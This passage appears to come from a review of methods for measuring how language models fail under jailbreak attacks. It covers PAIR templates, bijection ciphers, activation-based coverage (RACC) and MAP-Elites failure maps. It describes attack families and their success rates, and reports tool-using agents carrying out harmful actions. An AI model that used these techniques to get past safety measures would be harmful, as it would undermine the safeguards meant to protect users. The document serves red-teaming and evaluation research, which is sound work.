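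| Template | Mistral-7B, 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | Qwen3-0.6B, 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 19 | 42 | 53 | 28 | 53 | 61 |
| Logical appeal | 17 | 31 | 55 | 31 | 56 | 64 |
| Authority | 24 | 47 | 69 | 35 | 61 | 75 |
| At least one, as found | 48 | 75 | 88 | 66 | 88 | 93 |
| At least one, if independent | 49 | 79 | 93 | 68 | 92 | 96 |

The best configuration broke 69 requests on Mistral-7B, and all nine together broke 88. On Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 75 and 93. A developer who fixed only the requests that the authority template broke would therefore have missed about a fifth of the list. VSM was 0.425 for Mistral-7B and 0.312 for Qwen3-0.6B.

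#### Thirty-six versions of a cipher

The second case study used bijection learning, an attack that teaches the model a letter-substitution code through examples and then sends the request in that code. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal tested six values for the number of letters the code left unchanged and six for the number of examples, running all 36 combinations on the same 100 requests.

| Model | Best ASR (%) | Mean ASR (%) | VSM | Union Coverage (%) |
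|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52 | 7.1 | 0.864 | 85 |
| Mistral-7B | 81 | 15.9 | 0.803 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 2.7 | 0.842 | 43 |

On Mistral-7B, some version of the attack worked for every request on the list. But on all three models, the most successful setting used a "code" that left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request arrived in plain text. Codes that changed half the alphabet or more never worked on Qwen3-0.6B or Llama-3.1-8B. These small models probably could not read them, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read Base64. The low averages therefore partly reflect confusion, and the case study provides less evidence about ciphers than its name suggests.

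VSM also depends heavily on the list of settings. Keeping only the six settings with an unchanged alphabet lowers VSM on Mistral-7B from 0.80 to 0.19. In the PAIR study, the one-round and two-round runs are just shorter versions of the three-round attack, and excluding them lowers VSM from 0.425 to 0.14. Adding settings that hardly work raises VSM without changing the attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal ask authors to state which configurations they tried, and VSM means very little without that list.

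#### The matter of tries

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal agree that the best rate correctly describes the strongest single configuration. One could argue for reporting that rate because a sensible attacker will use the best setting, but they reply that an attacker is free to try the other settings too.

The union of 36 configurations has a higher success rate than the best single configuration, but it also gives the attacker 36 tries at each request instead of one. A fairer comparison would run the best configuration 36 times, which was not done. Repeated sampling alone can raise a success rate substantially, so some of the gap may come from the extra tries rather than the variety of configurations.

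The budget can also reverse a ranking, as it did for random edits and trained suffixes against GPT-4.1-mini. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a larger reversal when they compared eight attacks on 50 requests. On Vicuna-7B, an attack that rewrites the request, using up to 25 replies, led by 32 percentage points over a fictional-scenario template given one reply. When they limited the rewriting attack to one search of up to five replies and gave the template five replies, the template led by 50 points. Because the way the rewriting attack searched changed along with the number of replies, the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

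### What independent attacks would reach

A union well above the best single rate may be evidence that different versions of an attack exploit different weaknesses. Judging this requires comparing the union with the size it would have if the versions' successes were unrelated.

On Mistral-7B after one round, the study found that the three templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of the requests, and that at least one template succeeded on 48%. If no request had fallen to more than one template, this union would have been the sum, 60%. If the successes had been nested, with the most successful template breaking every request the other two broke, the union would have been 24%. If the successes had been independent, a request would have escaped all three templates with probability 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76 = 0.511, and the union would have been about 49%.

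The sets of requests that the templates broke differed about as much as they would by chance. Three runs of a single template could have done the same. If each run had a 20% chance of breaking any given request, three runs would break about 49% of requests (1 − 0.8³).

After three rounds, the templates overlap somewhat more in which requests they break. If they succeeded independently, at least one would break about 93% of the 100 requests, leaving roughly seven unbroken, but the study found twelve. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The simplest explanation is that some requests are hard for every template. In all six columns of the table, the share of requests broken by at least one template is lower than independence would give, though by no more than two points in the one-round runs.

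The overlap is much greater among the six bijection settings that left the alphabet unchanged and differed only in the number of examples. These settings broke mostly the same requests. If they had been independent, together they would have broken 95% of requests to Qwen3-0.6B, but they broke 83%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted figure was 49% and the actual figure was 31%.

Changing the code had a larger effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, the settings with an unchanged alphabet broke 31 requests in total, and those that changed eight letters broke 16. The union would be 42 requests if the two sets were independent and 47 if they did not overlap. The study found 43. On Qwen3-0.6B, the two groups broke 83 and 12 requests, and the union was 85, exactly as independence predicts. No result in either case study comes close to complete separation. These counts are small, but they suggest that, roughly, nearly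 identical attacks break the same requests, while the sets broken by less similar attacks are more or less independent.

The union can match the independence baseline even when the templates do not succeed independently, because two opposing effects can cancel. Requests that are hard for every template lower the union, just as they slow the growth of success rates under repeated sampling. If each template also does especially well on its own set of topics, that raises the union. Records for each request would help to separate the two effects, particularly with several runs of each configuration.

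More basically, a large union does not show that there are separate failure regions, because Union Coverage counts requests and does not measure the distance between prompts. Two templates might break the same request with prompts that are far apart, or different requests with prompts that are close together. Mistral-7B's Union Coverage of 100% is compatible with one huge region, dozens of small ones, or points scattered everywhere.

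### Different models have different weak points

Union Coverage describes how failures spread over requests on one model, while a benchmark of 13 attacks and ten models by Xu and colleagues shows how they spread over kinds of attack. The benchmark is part of Security Cube, their framework for testing attacks, defences and judges. They started from 200 HarmBench goals, kept each attack's original settings, and capped conversations at 20 turns. GPT-4o scored the replies, a second classifier checked the scores, and human reviewers settled disagreements.

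All ten models are from 2025 or earlier, so the success rates are out of date, but the pattern is still instructive. The next table shows the success rates, in percent, of six attacks on the four models with the lowest averages.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-Max | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM (request inside another task) | 0.0 | 27.0 | 79.5 | 68.5 |
| GPTFuzzer (mutated templates) | 15.5 | 64.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
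| PAIR (refined by another model) | 47.5 | 54.5 | 14.0 | 16.5 |
| CodeAttacker (programming task) | 69.5 | 28.0 | 40.0 | 33.0 |
| ActorBreaker (multi-turn) | 73.0 | 25.0 | 35.5 | 53.0 |
| CipherChat (encoding) | 13.0 | 15.5 | 42.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of all 13 attacks | 35.1 | 23.6 | 23.2 | 16.8 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same average attack success rate. (The paper's text gives Claude's as about 17%, but the 13 figures in its table average 23.2%.) However, GPTFuzzer succeeded on 64% of requests to Gemini and 1% of requests to Claude, while ReNeLLM did far better against Claude. Across all 13 attacks, the correlation between the two models' success rates is 0.04, so an attack's success rate against one is almost no help in predicting its rate against the other. Claude and o1-mini are more alike, with a correlation of 0.76, but this falls to about 0.5 without ReNeLLM.

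Averages over models can mislead just as badly. LLM-Adaptive, which optimises the text of the prompt, had an average success rate of 58% across ten models, but it succeeded on more than 90% of requests to six of them and on 5% or fewer to the other four. Xu and colleagues measure this unevenness with a concentration index, the sum of the squares of each model's share of the attack's total success. With ten models, the lowest possible value is 0.10, which means the attack works equally well on all of them. LLM-Adaptive scores 0.16, about what it would score if it worked equally well on six models and never on the rest. ActorBreaker, the multi-turn attack, scores 0.11 because it worked to some extent on all ten.

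These profiles may depend partly on the list of requests used in the test. To check whether newer models did better simply because they had trained on HarmBench, Xu and colleagues repeated the attacks on nine of the models with a new set of goals that overlapped with HarmBench as little as possible. The newer models still did better on average, but some individual results changed a lot. ReNeLLM's success rate against Claude fell from 79.5% to 36%. Against Qwen2.5-Max, ReNeLLM's success rate rose from 0% to 66% and LLM-Adaptive's from 0% to 74%. The two zeros may reflect training on HarmBench, a filter that happened to catch those prompts, or some difference between the two runs. A zero on one list of requests is therefore weak evidence that a model resists a whole family of attacks.

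We also cannot calculate Union Coverage from the table, because it gives each attack's success rate but not which requests the attack broke. For Claude, we know only that the 13 attacks together broke at least 79.5% of requests, since ReNeLLM alone broke that many.

In a more recent study, Maple, Yucel and colleagues tested eight open models, five of them large, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-OSS 120B. They gave each model 264 requests in 11 hazard categories, first plainly and then through 11 single-turn attacks. The share of unsafe replies rose by 7.6 points under attack, from 11.1% to 18.7%. The rise was about 21 points for the three smaller models, so the five large ones averaged close to zero, and three of those five gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to the plain requests.

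Such models may have learned to recognise and refuse prompts that look like jailbreaks, or they may have failed to understand the disguised request. The automated judge also tended to label safe replies as unsafe. Attacks can also change which requests fail even when the gap is near zero. If an attack breaks ten requests that the model refuses when they are plainly worded, but loses ten others that the model would have answered, the two rates are equal even though the contents of the failure set have changed a good deal.

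### Measuring coverage from activations

Software engineers have long judged a set of tests by how much of the program it runs, because tests cannot find bugs in code they never run. Researchers adapted this idea to neural networks as neuron coverage, which in its simplest form is the share of a network's units that at least one test input activates strongly. Neuron coverage works badly for safety tests of language models, because almost any new text activates new units, whether or not it relates to harm.

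*RACC* (representation-aware coverage criteria), by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), measures coverage only along directions related to harmful requests. The method needs access to the model's activations and has three steps.

The method starts with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, balanced across categories such as violence, fraud and harassment. It runs the model on each prompt x and records the activation h(x) at a middle layer. Principal component analysis then finds the 64 directions, v₁ to v₆₄, along which these activations vary most.

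Next comes the suite under test. For each prompt x, the method subtracts the calibration average μ from the activation and measures how far the result extends along each direction:

f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ).

Wei, Zhang and colleagues call this number a concept activation. On Vicuna-7B, the highest-scoring prompts were about deception for the first direction, making weapons for the fourth, and self-harm for the ninth.

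The last step turns the concept activations of the whole suite into six scores, each between 0 and 1. Three look at the directions singly:

- Safety feature coverage is the share of directions on which at least one prompt exceeds a threshold.
- Top-k feature coverage is stricter. It counts a direction only if it is among the two strongest for some prompt.
- Feature intensity coverage divides the range of each direction into ten bins and counts the bins that the suite fills, so it rewards weak activations as well as strong ones.

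The other three look at combinations. They use 32 clusters, which the method finds beforehand among the calibration prompts.

- Semantic cluster coverage is the share of clusters that contain at least one test prompt.
- Pairwise concept coverage is the share of pairs of directions that some prompt activates together.
- Cluster boundary coverage is the share of clusters with a test prompt that is nearest to that cluster but far from its centre. The idea is that successful attacks often lie in the sparse areas between familiar kinds of request.

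#### Tests against padding

A useful coverage score should rise when a test suite gains new kinds of harmful prompt and stay the same when it gains only filler. Wei, Zhang and colleagues enlarged a plain suite of harmful prompts in four ways, adding more harmful prompts from the same source, rewordings of existing prompts, harmless instructions, or successful jailbreaks. They did this for two benchmarks, SorryBench and ORBench-Toxic, on three models with about 7 billion parameters. The table shows the average percentage change in coverage relative to the plain suite for the six RACC scores and five kinds of neuron coverage.

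| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8 | +8.8 | +11.0 | +7.9 |
| Rewordings | +1.7 | +7.8 | +6.7 | +21.7 |
| Harmless instructions | +0.8 | +21.6 | +2.7 | +43.3 |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7 | +9.6 | +17.9 | +12.9 |

Adding harmless instructions to the harmful prompts raises neuron coverage more than anything else does, but barely changes RACC. When harmless instructions replaced harmful prompts, RACC fell by 5% on SorryBench and 10% on ORBench, while neuron coverage still rose.

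RACC also increases with the variety of prompts in a suite. When a 100-prompt suite covered ten categories of harm instead of two, RACC was 52% higher, while neuron coverage was 1% higher. RACC can also help testers choose attack prompts. From a pool in which 70% of the attack prompts had failed, selection guided by RACC had found 110 to 115 successful prompts by the halfway point, compared with 89 for selection guided by neuron coverage.

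The evidence that RACC responds specifically to jailbreaks is much weaker. On SorryBench, adding jailbreaks to the suite raised neuron coverage more than it raised RACC. Jailbreaks also raised RACC only slightly more than ordinary harmful prompts did (7.7% against 5.8%), and on Vicuna-7B there was no difference. In further runs on Vicuna with varied thresholds, ordinary harmful prompts raised each of the first three scores at least as much as jailbreaks did at every threshold setting on SorryBench, although the paper's text describes the opposite. RACC is good at ignoring padding, but these results don't clearly show that it can distinguish jailbreaks from ordinary harmful prompts.

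This is less surprising given that the directions represent topics, such as deception, weapons and self-harm, and that the calibration prompts are mostly direct requests that differ in topic. A suite that used one attack on fifty topics could therefore score higher than one that used fifty attacks on a single topic.

### Failures outside the calibrated directions

The 64 directions don't span the whole activation space. Any activation splits into a part that they capture and a remainder:

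h(x) − μ = f₁(x)v₁ + … + f₆₄(x)v₆₄ + r(x).

RACC uses the first part and discards r(x). If a prompt moves the model's activations mainly in directions where the calibration prompts hardly differed, nearly all of that movement falls in r(x), so the prompt adds little to coverage even if it succeeds every time.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues calibrated RACC on only two of ORBench's ten categories and then scored three suites, each with 100 prompts from two categories. Compared with a suite from the same two categories, a suite that shared one of them scored 10% lower, and a suite that shared neither scored 25% lower. The second drop was 34% for the three scores based on combinations. These results show, as they claim, that RACC measures the concepts it was calibrated on. But all three suites were equally large and varied. A tester who had left a category out of the calibration set would mistake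 the prompts covering it for poor ones.

If someone notices that a topic is missing from the calibration set, they can add it. Unfamiliar forms are harder to cover, because a calibration set of direct English requests is likely to miss many of the forms that lead to mismatched generalisation. The experiments do not break the jailbreaks down by attack family, so they don't show how RACC treats ciphers or rare languages. A tester could get some warning by reporting the size of the remainder, r(x), alongside the six scores, since a large remainder would mean that the calibrated directions describe the prompt badly.

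High coverage also doesn't mean that a suite has found failures. RACC measures coverage from the prompt's activations, not the model's reply, so a prompt that the model refuses counts as much as one it obeys. On Vicuna-7B, the ORBench prompt that contributed most to pairwise concept coverage was a harmless question about how the model protects user data from hackers. This question activated 24 of the 64 directions at once.

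## Mapping failures on a grid of prompt features

RACC measures how varied a set of prompts is, regardless of the model's replies. A more direct approach is to sort prompts into a grid by a few interpretable features, such as how indirect the request is, and record the most harmful reply found in each cell. The grid summarizes the failure set on a single page. Munshi and colleagues built such grids in *Manifold of Failure* and found failures in 93.9% of the cells explored for Llama-3-8B, though that figure is easy to overinterpret.

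### Keeping one prompt in every cell

Most search algorithms look for a single best answer. A jailbreak search that rewards only success tends to return many variants of one trick. Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of answers that are good and differ from one another.

The standard method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, developed partly on robot designs. In their example the user picks two features, height and weight, and the algorithm looks for the fastest robot at each combination of the two. Applied to jailbreaks, it works like this:

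1. Choose the features and divide each into bins, which gives a grid of cells.
2. Send some starting prompts to the target model, score the harm in each reply, and put each prompt in the cell that matches its features.
3. Pick a stored prompt at random and alter it.
4. Send the altered prompt to the target, score the reply, and find the cell where the new prompt belongs.
5. If that cell is empty, or its stored prompt has a lower score, store the new prompt there. Otherwise discard it.
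6. Repeat from step 3 until the budget runs out.

Each cell holds at most one prompt, called its elite. A cell can stay empty because no prompt has that combination of features or because the search never found one, and the finished map looks the same either way.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) was the first paper to use this kind of search to find jailbreaks. Its grid has ten risk categories and ten attack styles. After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged that about 92 of the 100 stored prompts worked against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98 against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The search did worse when each cell could build only on its own prompts, so an attack that works for one risk or style is often a useful starting point for another.

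They also found that one attack can fill much of a grid. Their method normally discards an altered prompt that is too similar to its parent. Without this filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the search reused its best prompts across many cells, which raised a measure of shared wording among the stored prompts from 0.42 to 0.79.

Samvelyan and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B to refuse prompts from 12 of their finished grids. On prompts from three other grids, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the retrained model reached 39%. The model refused nearly all prompts that resembled the old elites, but its failure set still contained prompts that the earlier searches had not found.

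### The *Manifold of Failure* maps

Munshi and colleagues used MAP-Elites to study the shape of the failure set. Their horizontal axis runs from a direct request (0) to a highly metaphorical or hypothetical one (1), and the vertical axis runs from no claimed authority (0) to an administrator or expert persona (1). A language model scores every prompt on both axes. Each axis is divided into 25 bins of width 0.04, so the grid has 625 cells.

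The search began with 100 prompts spread across the kinds of harm and then made 15,000 alterations. Half of these shifted a prompt along one of the two axes. The rest included paraphrases and combinations of two stored prompts. The target models answered at temperature 0.7, in at most 500 tokens.

Two judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled each reply safe or unsafe in ten harm categories and gave a confidence for each label. Alignment Deviation takes the highest category score:

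AD(p) = max over c of JudgeScore_c(p),

where c runs over the categories. A cell fails if its stored prompt has an AD above 0.5.

| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells filled, of 625 | 394 | 227 | 452 |
| Failing cells | 370 | 146 | 0 |
| Failing share of filled cells | 93.9% | 64.3% | 0% |
| Failing share of the whole grid | 59.2% | 23.4% | 0% |
| Mean AD of filled cells | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
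| Highest AD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The three maps look very different. Llama-3-8B's values are close to 1.0 except in a few narrow channels, where they are lower. On GPT-OSS-20B's map, failing and safe cells are mixed together, and most failures are among fairly direct requests that claim little or moderate authority. GPT-5-Mini's values are almost uniform, just below 0.5.

The fourth row is not from the paper, which gives percentages only of filled cells. The difference is large for GPT-OSS-20B because nearly two thirds of its grid is blank. Most of the blank cells are at high indirection, a region that Munshi and colleagues describe as "largely unexplored or safe", without distinguishing unexplored cells from safe ones.

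### How much a failing cell shows

Each cell records only its worst result, so every cell in a failing patch contains at least one prompt that caused a failure, though most prompts there may not cause one.

A map can show failures in almost every cell even if few prompts fail. The search sent about 15,100 prompts to Llama-3-8B and filled 394 cells, an average of about 38 prompts per filled cell. If every prompt had an independent 7% chance of failing, 38 prompts per cell would produce at least one failure in 1 − 0.93³⁸, or about 94%, of the cells, as on the actual map. The true failure rate may be far higher than 7%, but the published map would look much the same at 7% as at 90%. The calculation is rough because the search builds on prompts that already score well, so its prompts were neither independent nor evenly spread.

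An elite may also hold its cell by chance. At temperature 0.7, a prompt that the model usually refuses can take a cell with one harmful reply and keep it for the rest of the search. Resending each elite several times would show how many of the 370 failures are repeatable, but Munshi and colleagues report no such test.

Safe cells are more informative for the same reason. If none of 15,100 prompts to GPT-5-Mini produced a failure, the failure rate for prompts of that kind is probably below about 0.02%, again assuming that the prompts are independent and the judges are accurate. However, this estimate applies only to the kinds of prompt that the search generated, and doesn't cover the 173 cells it left blank.

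#### The missing topic axis

The grid has no axis for the topic of the request, but the search can change topics. It will therefore tend to fill each cell with prompts about the topic where the model's safeguards are weakest.

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran MAP-Elites on four generations of Google's Gemma models, using a grid of six attack strategies, six encodings and the harm categories of HarmBench. For Gemma 3, the stored attacks succeeded in 34% of cells overall, but in 83% of the cybercrime cells, 80% of the misinformation cells and no more than 17% of the cells in any other category.

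A third of the cells in Mitra's grid fail. If we removed the harm category and kept the worst result for each pair of strategy and encoding, at least 83% of the pairs would fail on cybercrime alone, even though the model and its replies would be the same. Llama-3-8B's plateau could have a similar cause. One of the ten AD categories is regulated advice, such as medical or legal guidance, and a model that gives such advice freely could score high across the grid while refusing requests about weapons. Munshi and colleagues could check this by publishing the category responsible for each cell's score.

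#### How the search affects the map

How full a map looks also depends on the method used to search it. *T-MAP* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, shows this on a single model, GPT-5-mini. It uses a grid of eight risk categories and eight attack styles, and counts an attack as realised only if the agent completes the harmful action. The agent worked with code, Slack, Gmail, a web browser or files, and the table gives averages over these five settings.

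| Search method | Cells refused (%) | Cells with a realised attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt per cell | 87.8 | 1.9 |
| Repeated independent prompts | 63.1 | 10.0 |
| Refining each cell's own prompt | 50.3 | 15.6 |
| Evolution in the style of *Rainbow Teaming* | 23.1 | 32.5 |
| T-MAP, which also learns from the agent's actions | 12.5 | 57.8 |

All but the first method had 300 prompts per setting. The agent and the cells were the same in every row, but the share of cells found to fail rose from 2% to 58%. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) also found that coverage depends on the attack method. They trained several specialised attacker models instead of one and reached about 28% more of their grid than earlier training methods did.

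The share of cells where a search finds failures is a lower bound on the share where the model can fail, because a better search would find more. Comparing two models by their maps requires the same search, budget and judge for both, and some reason to think that the search suits both models equally well.

### Checking the comparison methods

Munshi and colleagues gave four other methods the same budget of 15,000 queries and placed the resulting prompts on the same grid. GCG optimises suffixes, and TAP has a second model grow and prune a tree of candidate prompts. The table shows the published coverage percentages, converted into numbers of cells, beside the reported number of failing cells.

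| Method | Llama-3-8B, filled | Failing | GPT-OSS-20B, filled | Failing | GPT-5-Mini, filled | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 33 | 30 | 5 | 3 | 31 | 0 |
| GCG | 45 | 173 | 217 | 0 | – | – |
| TAP | 261 | 255 | 160 | 68 | 188 | 0 |
| PAIR | 384 | 291 | 395 | 73 | 366 | 0 |
| MAP-Elites | 394 | 370 | 227 | 146 | 452 | 0 |

The GCG entry for Llama-3-8B cannot be right, because it lists failures in 173 cells while its coverage of 7.20% equals only 45 cells. Perhaps 173 counts prompts instead of cells, or one of the two numbers is wrong. The GCG entry for GPT-OSS-20B is also odd. GCG adds a meaningless string to a request, which should barely alter the request's indirection or claimed authority, yet it supposedly spread over 217 cells. The comparison with GCG is best ignored.

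On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled 395 cells, far more than MAP-Elites, but only 73 of them failed. Munshi and colleagues count this in favour of MAP-Elites, since 64.3% of its cells failed against 18.5% of PAIR's. But both searches attacked the same model, so the percentage of cells that fail depends on the search method as well as the model. Someone who saw only the PAIR map would call GPT-OSS-20B fairly safe. Together the two searches found failures in 146 to 219 cells, or 23% to 35% of the grid, depending on how many failing cells they had in common.

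The paper also sums AD over all filled cells to get a quality-diversity score. It describes GPT-5-Mini's score as the lowest of the three, but its table lists 213.2 for GPT-5-Mini and 165.8 for GPT-OSS-20B. This error doesn't affect the main results. A model with no failing cells can score higher than one with 146 just because the search filled more of its grid, so the sum is a poor measure of danger.

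Another comparison replaces AD with an ordinary toxicity score, which would miss calmly worded harms such as misinformation. The mean score falls from 0.931 to 0.726 on Llama-3-8B, from 0.730 to 0.569 on GPT-OSS-20B, and from 0.472 to 0.368 on GPT-5-Mini. Each new mean is 0.78 times the old one, to within rounding. Three separate runs would be unlikely to agree this closely, and the accompanying text is mostly argument about what the effect should be, so the new means look like estimates and are not evidence that AD finds failures a toxicity score would miss.

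### The ceiling at 0.50

GPT-5-Mini's scores peak at exactly 0.50. Munshi and colleagues attribute this ceiling to a stronger kind of alignment. Bhatt and colleagues also treat it as a real property of the model when they conclude that its failure set is empty at that threshold.

The round number may come from the scoring. Each judge gives both a label and a confidence score, but the paper doesn't explain how these become a single score for a category. One simple method would be to average the judges' vote, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and their mean confidence at equal weight:

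score = 0.5 × vote + 0.5 × mean confidence.

A reply that both judges label safe could then score up to 0.5 on confidence alone, but no higher. This formula is a guess, but the other results fit it well. PAIR and TAP also peaked at exactly 0.50 on GPT-5-Mini, and GCG peaked at 0.5 on GPT-OSS-20B, where three of the other methods reached 1.0 and random prompts reached 0.97. Since the same ceiling appears on two models and under four methods, it more likely comes from the scoring than from GPT-5-Mini.

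Under this explanation, the finding of no failing cells would still hold, since it would mean that the judges never agreed on an unsafe label. But the mean AD of 0.47, which Munshi and colleagues describe as uniform moderate deviation, would need a different interpretation. Under the formula, it implies a mean confidence of about 0.94. This is unlikely to be confidence that the replies were harmful, because the judges labeled them safe. If it is confidence in the label, the map mostly records how certain the judges were that the replies were safe. That still doesn't explain why parts of the GPT-OSS-20B map fall close to zero, since safe replies there should also have received confident labels. Munshi and colleagues have released their code, and reading it could settle the question.

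An earlier study, *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026), shows the same effect more plainly. It mapped several models by strategy, encoding and prompt length. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every strategy peaked at 0.4. The judge was a simple program that looked for refusal phrases and gave 0.4 to any ambiguous reply, so the equal peaks show only that each strategy's highest-scoring replies were ambiguous. With no cell scoring higher than any other, the search also had no basis for choosing which prompts to alter. Mitra therefore doesn't claim that Claude would withstand a larger search.

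### Patches without attraction

Munshi and colleagues call a connected group of failing cells a "behavioral attraction basin", in which different prompts are drawn towards similar failures. The term comes from the study of systems that change over time, where a basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a system ends up in the same state. The experiment includes no such process. To show attraction, one would have to start from many prompts, alter them repeatedly without selecting for harm, and find that they drift towards the same failure. The map also doesn't show that neighbouring failures are alike, because AD keeps only the highest of ten ratings, so one cell may hold a failure about fraud and the next a failure about self-harm.

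What the maps do contain is adjacent cells with high scores, and some adjacency would arise however the failures were arranged.

Half of the alterations push a prompt along an axis, so a successful prompt often produces a slightly more indirect or more authoritative copy in a nearby cell. In one sense, this is what a failure region should look like, since the attack still works when its framing changes. But the "370 distinct niches" on Llama-3-8B may therefore not be 370 different weaknesses. *Rainbow Teaming* needed a filter to keep copies of one prompt from spreading, and *Manifold of Failure* does not describe one.

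Errors in scoring the axes would also spread one failure over several cells. The bins are only 0.04 wide, so an error of up to 0.1 in either direction on both axes could put the same prompt in any of about 25 cells. The paper doesn't report how consistently the model scores a prompt or whether people would agree with its scores. Samvelyan and colleagues did not trust a classifier to sort finished prompts, so they chose the cell in advance and asked for a prompt to fit it.

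Large patches can also form by chance. If someone colours the cells of a large square grid at random, a single patch stretching from edge to edge appears once about 59% of them are coloured. Llama-3-8B's failing cells make up 59.2% of its grid, so its one huge basin is weak evidence for structure.

GPT-OSS-20B offers a better test, because its failures cover less than a quarter of the grid. They seem to cluster at low indirection, but the search also filled the most cells there. One could test for clustering by shuffling the 146 failing labels among the 227 filled cells many times and counting how often patches as large as the real ones appear by chance. Munshi and colleagues did not report such a test. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a cell's score from the scores around it. If its predictions for held-out cells were more accurate than a plain average, that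 would be good evidence that the surface is continuous, but they do not report this comparison.

#### The horizontal bands

All three maps have horizontal bands, narrow ranges of claimed authority in which AD changes abruptly. On Llama-3-8B, AD is lower in thin bands at authority levels of about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80. Munshi and colleagues suggest that models have thresholds for recognising authority, beyond which their compliance rises or falls.

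The scoring model could also produce bands. Language models asked for a number between 0 and 1 tend to give some values more often than others. Rows at the less common values would then receive few prompts, and because each cell keeps its worst result, a cell with three tries will usually look safer than one with a hundred. But the bands do not line up across models. Llama-3-8B's safe channels at 0.35 and 0.80 fall within or at the edge of ranges where GPT-OSS-20B scores high, and a fault only in how prompts are scored should affect every target in much the same way. Counting the prompts that landed in each row would help to distinguish the two explanations.

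### What two axes leave out

Mouret and Clune leave the choice of features to the user, so a map can only show variation that the user chose to measure. Indirection and claimed authority are useful features for role-play and persuasion, which work by changing how a request sounds, but much less useful for encodings, rare languages and optimised suffixes. A plain request and its translation into a rare language would fall in the same cell or a nearby one, even though mismatched generalisation predicts that the model treats them differently. The maps also cover only single prompts, so they exclude multi-turn attacks.

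More axes would help, but each one multiplies the number of cells. A third axis with 25 bins would raise the number from 625 to 15,625, more than the number of prompts in the whole experiment. Researchers who want several features therefore use coarse ones. Mitra's three-axis grid for the Gemma models has 288 cells. Its axes are categories that the program sets when it builds a prompt, so no model has to classify the prompt.

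A search can also work without preset axes. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts into "species" by the similarity of their text and breeds them according to how these groups connect. The groups depend on the prompts the search finds, which removes the bias of hand-picked features. However, the groups have no predefined meaning, and similar text doesn't guarantee similar behaviour, as the example of deleting a "not" shows.

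A grid of this kind cannot put an upper limit on the severity of a model's worst failure. Shihab and Afrin (2026) explain why in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*. They study models that grade steps of reasoning, but their argument also applies here. They distinguish between cells that a search has visited, cells where it has found a failure, and cells where someone has proved an upper limit on the harm. Coverage in *Manifold of Failure* refers to visited cells. In a simulation with 576 cells of known severity, Shihab and Afrin repaired every cell that the search reached. When it had reached 96% of them, the worst remaining cell still had 62% of the original maximum severity.

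For a real guarantee one must know how quickly harm can change with distance. Suppose that moving a distance d from one prompt to another changes the harm score by at most L × d, that every possible prompt lies within distance r of a tested one, and that no tested prompt scores above ε. Then

worst possible score ≤ ε + L × r.

We can't get L or r from a grid of indirection and authority, because two prompts in the same cell can differ in every other way. This is the main reason GPT-5-Mini's clean map is good evidence about the prompts tried but weak evidence about other prompts.

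### Later maps and newer models

No one appears to have independently replicated the three *Manifold of Failure* maps. Mitra's Gemma study is the nearest substitute, because it ran every search three times from different random starts. The results varied widely. On Gemma 2, the share of successful attacks ranged from 10% to 31% across the three runs, and in the cybercrime cells it was 11%, 81% and 50%. A single run could therefore have made cybercrime look like a minor weakness or a severe one. Munshi and colleagues give one map per model and don't report variation between runs, so a second run might not reproduce the finer details of their maps, such as the exact position of a channel.

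Some differences between models are larger than this noise. All three runs on Gemma 3 had higher attack success rates than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. The averages were 34% for Gemma 3, 19% for Gemma 2 and 12% for Gemma 4. Gemma 3 also had the highest rate on the 400 HarmBench requests sent without any search, at 11% against about 5% for the others. Mitra describes these results as a consistent pattern but doesn't claim statistical significance, because three runs per model are too few. The first version of the study reported much higher success rates because it counted every reply that was not a refusal as a success. Gemma 3 fails in 69% of cells by that measure.

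The contrast between GPT-5-Mini's chat map and the *T-MAP* results is harder to attribute to noise. In chat, the model failed in none of the 452 cells. As an agent with tools, it carried out a harmful action in more than half of the cells overall, ranging from 38% with a web browser to 84% with files. The studies differ in their axes, judges and search methods, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a model with a safe chat map is also safe when it can send emails and run code. *T-MAP* also reports successful attacks on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

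*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) uses a different design and provides the closest thing to a map of failures in recent frontier models. Franco tested three Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A panel of five judge models checked every apparent success, which counted only if at least four agreed. The figures are the percentages of attempts that succeeded.

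| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (tree search by another model) | 8.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
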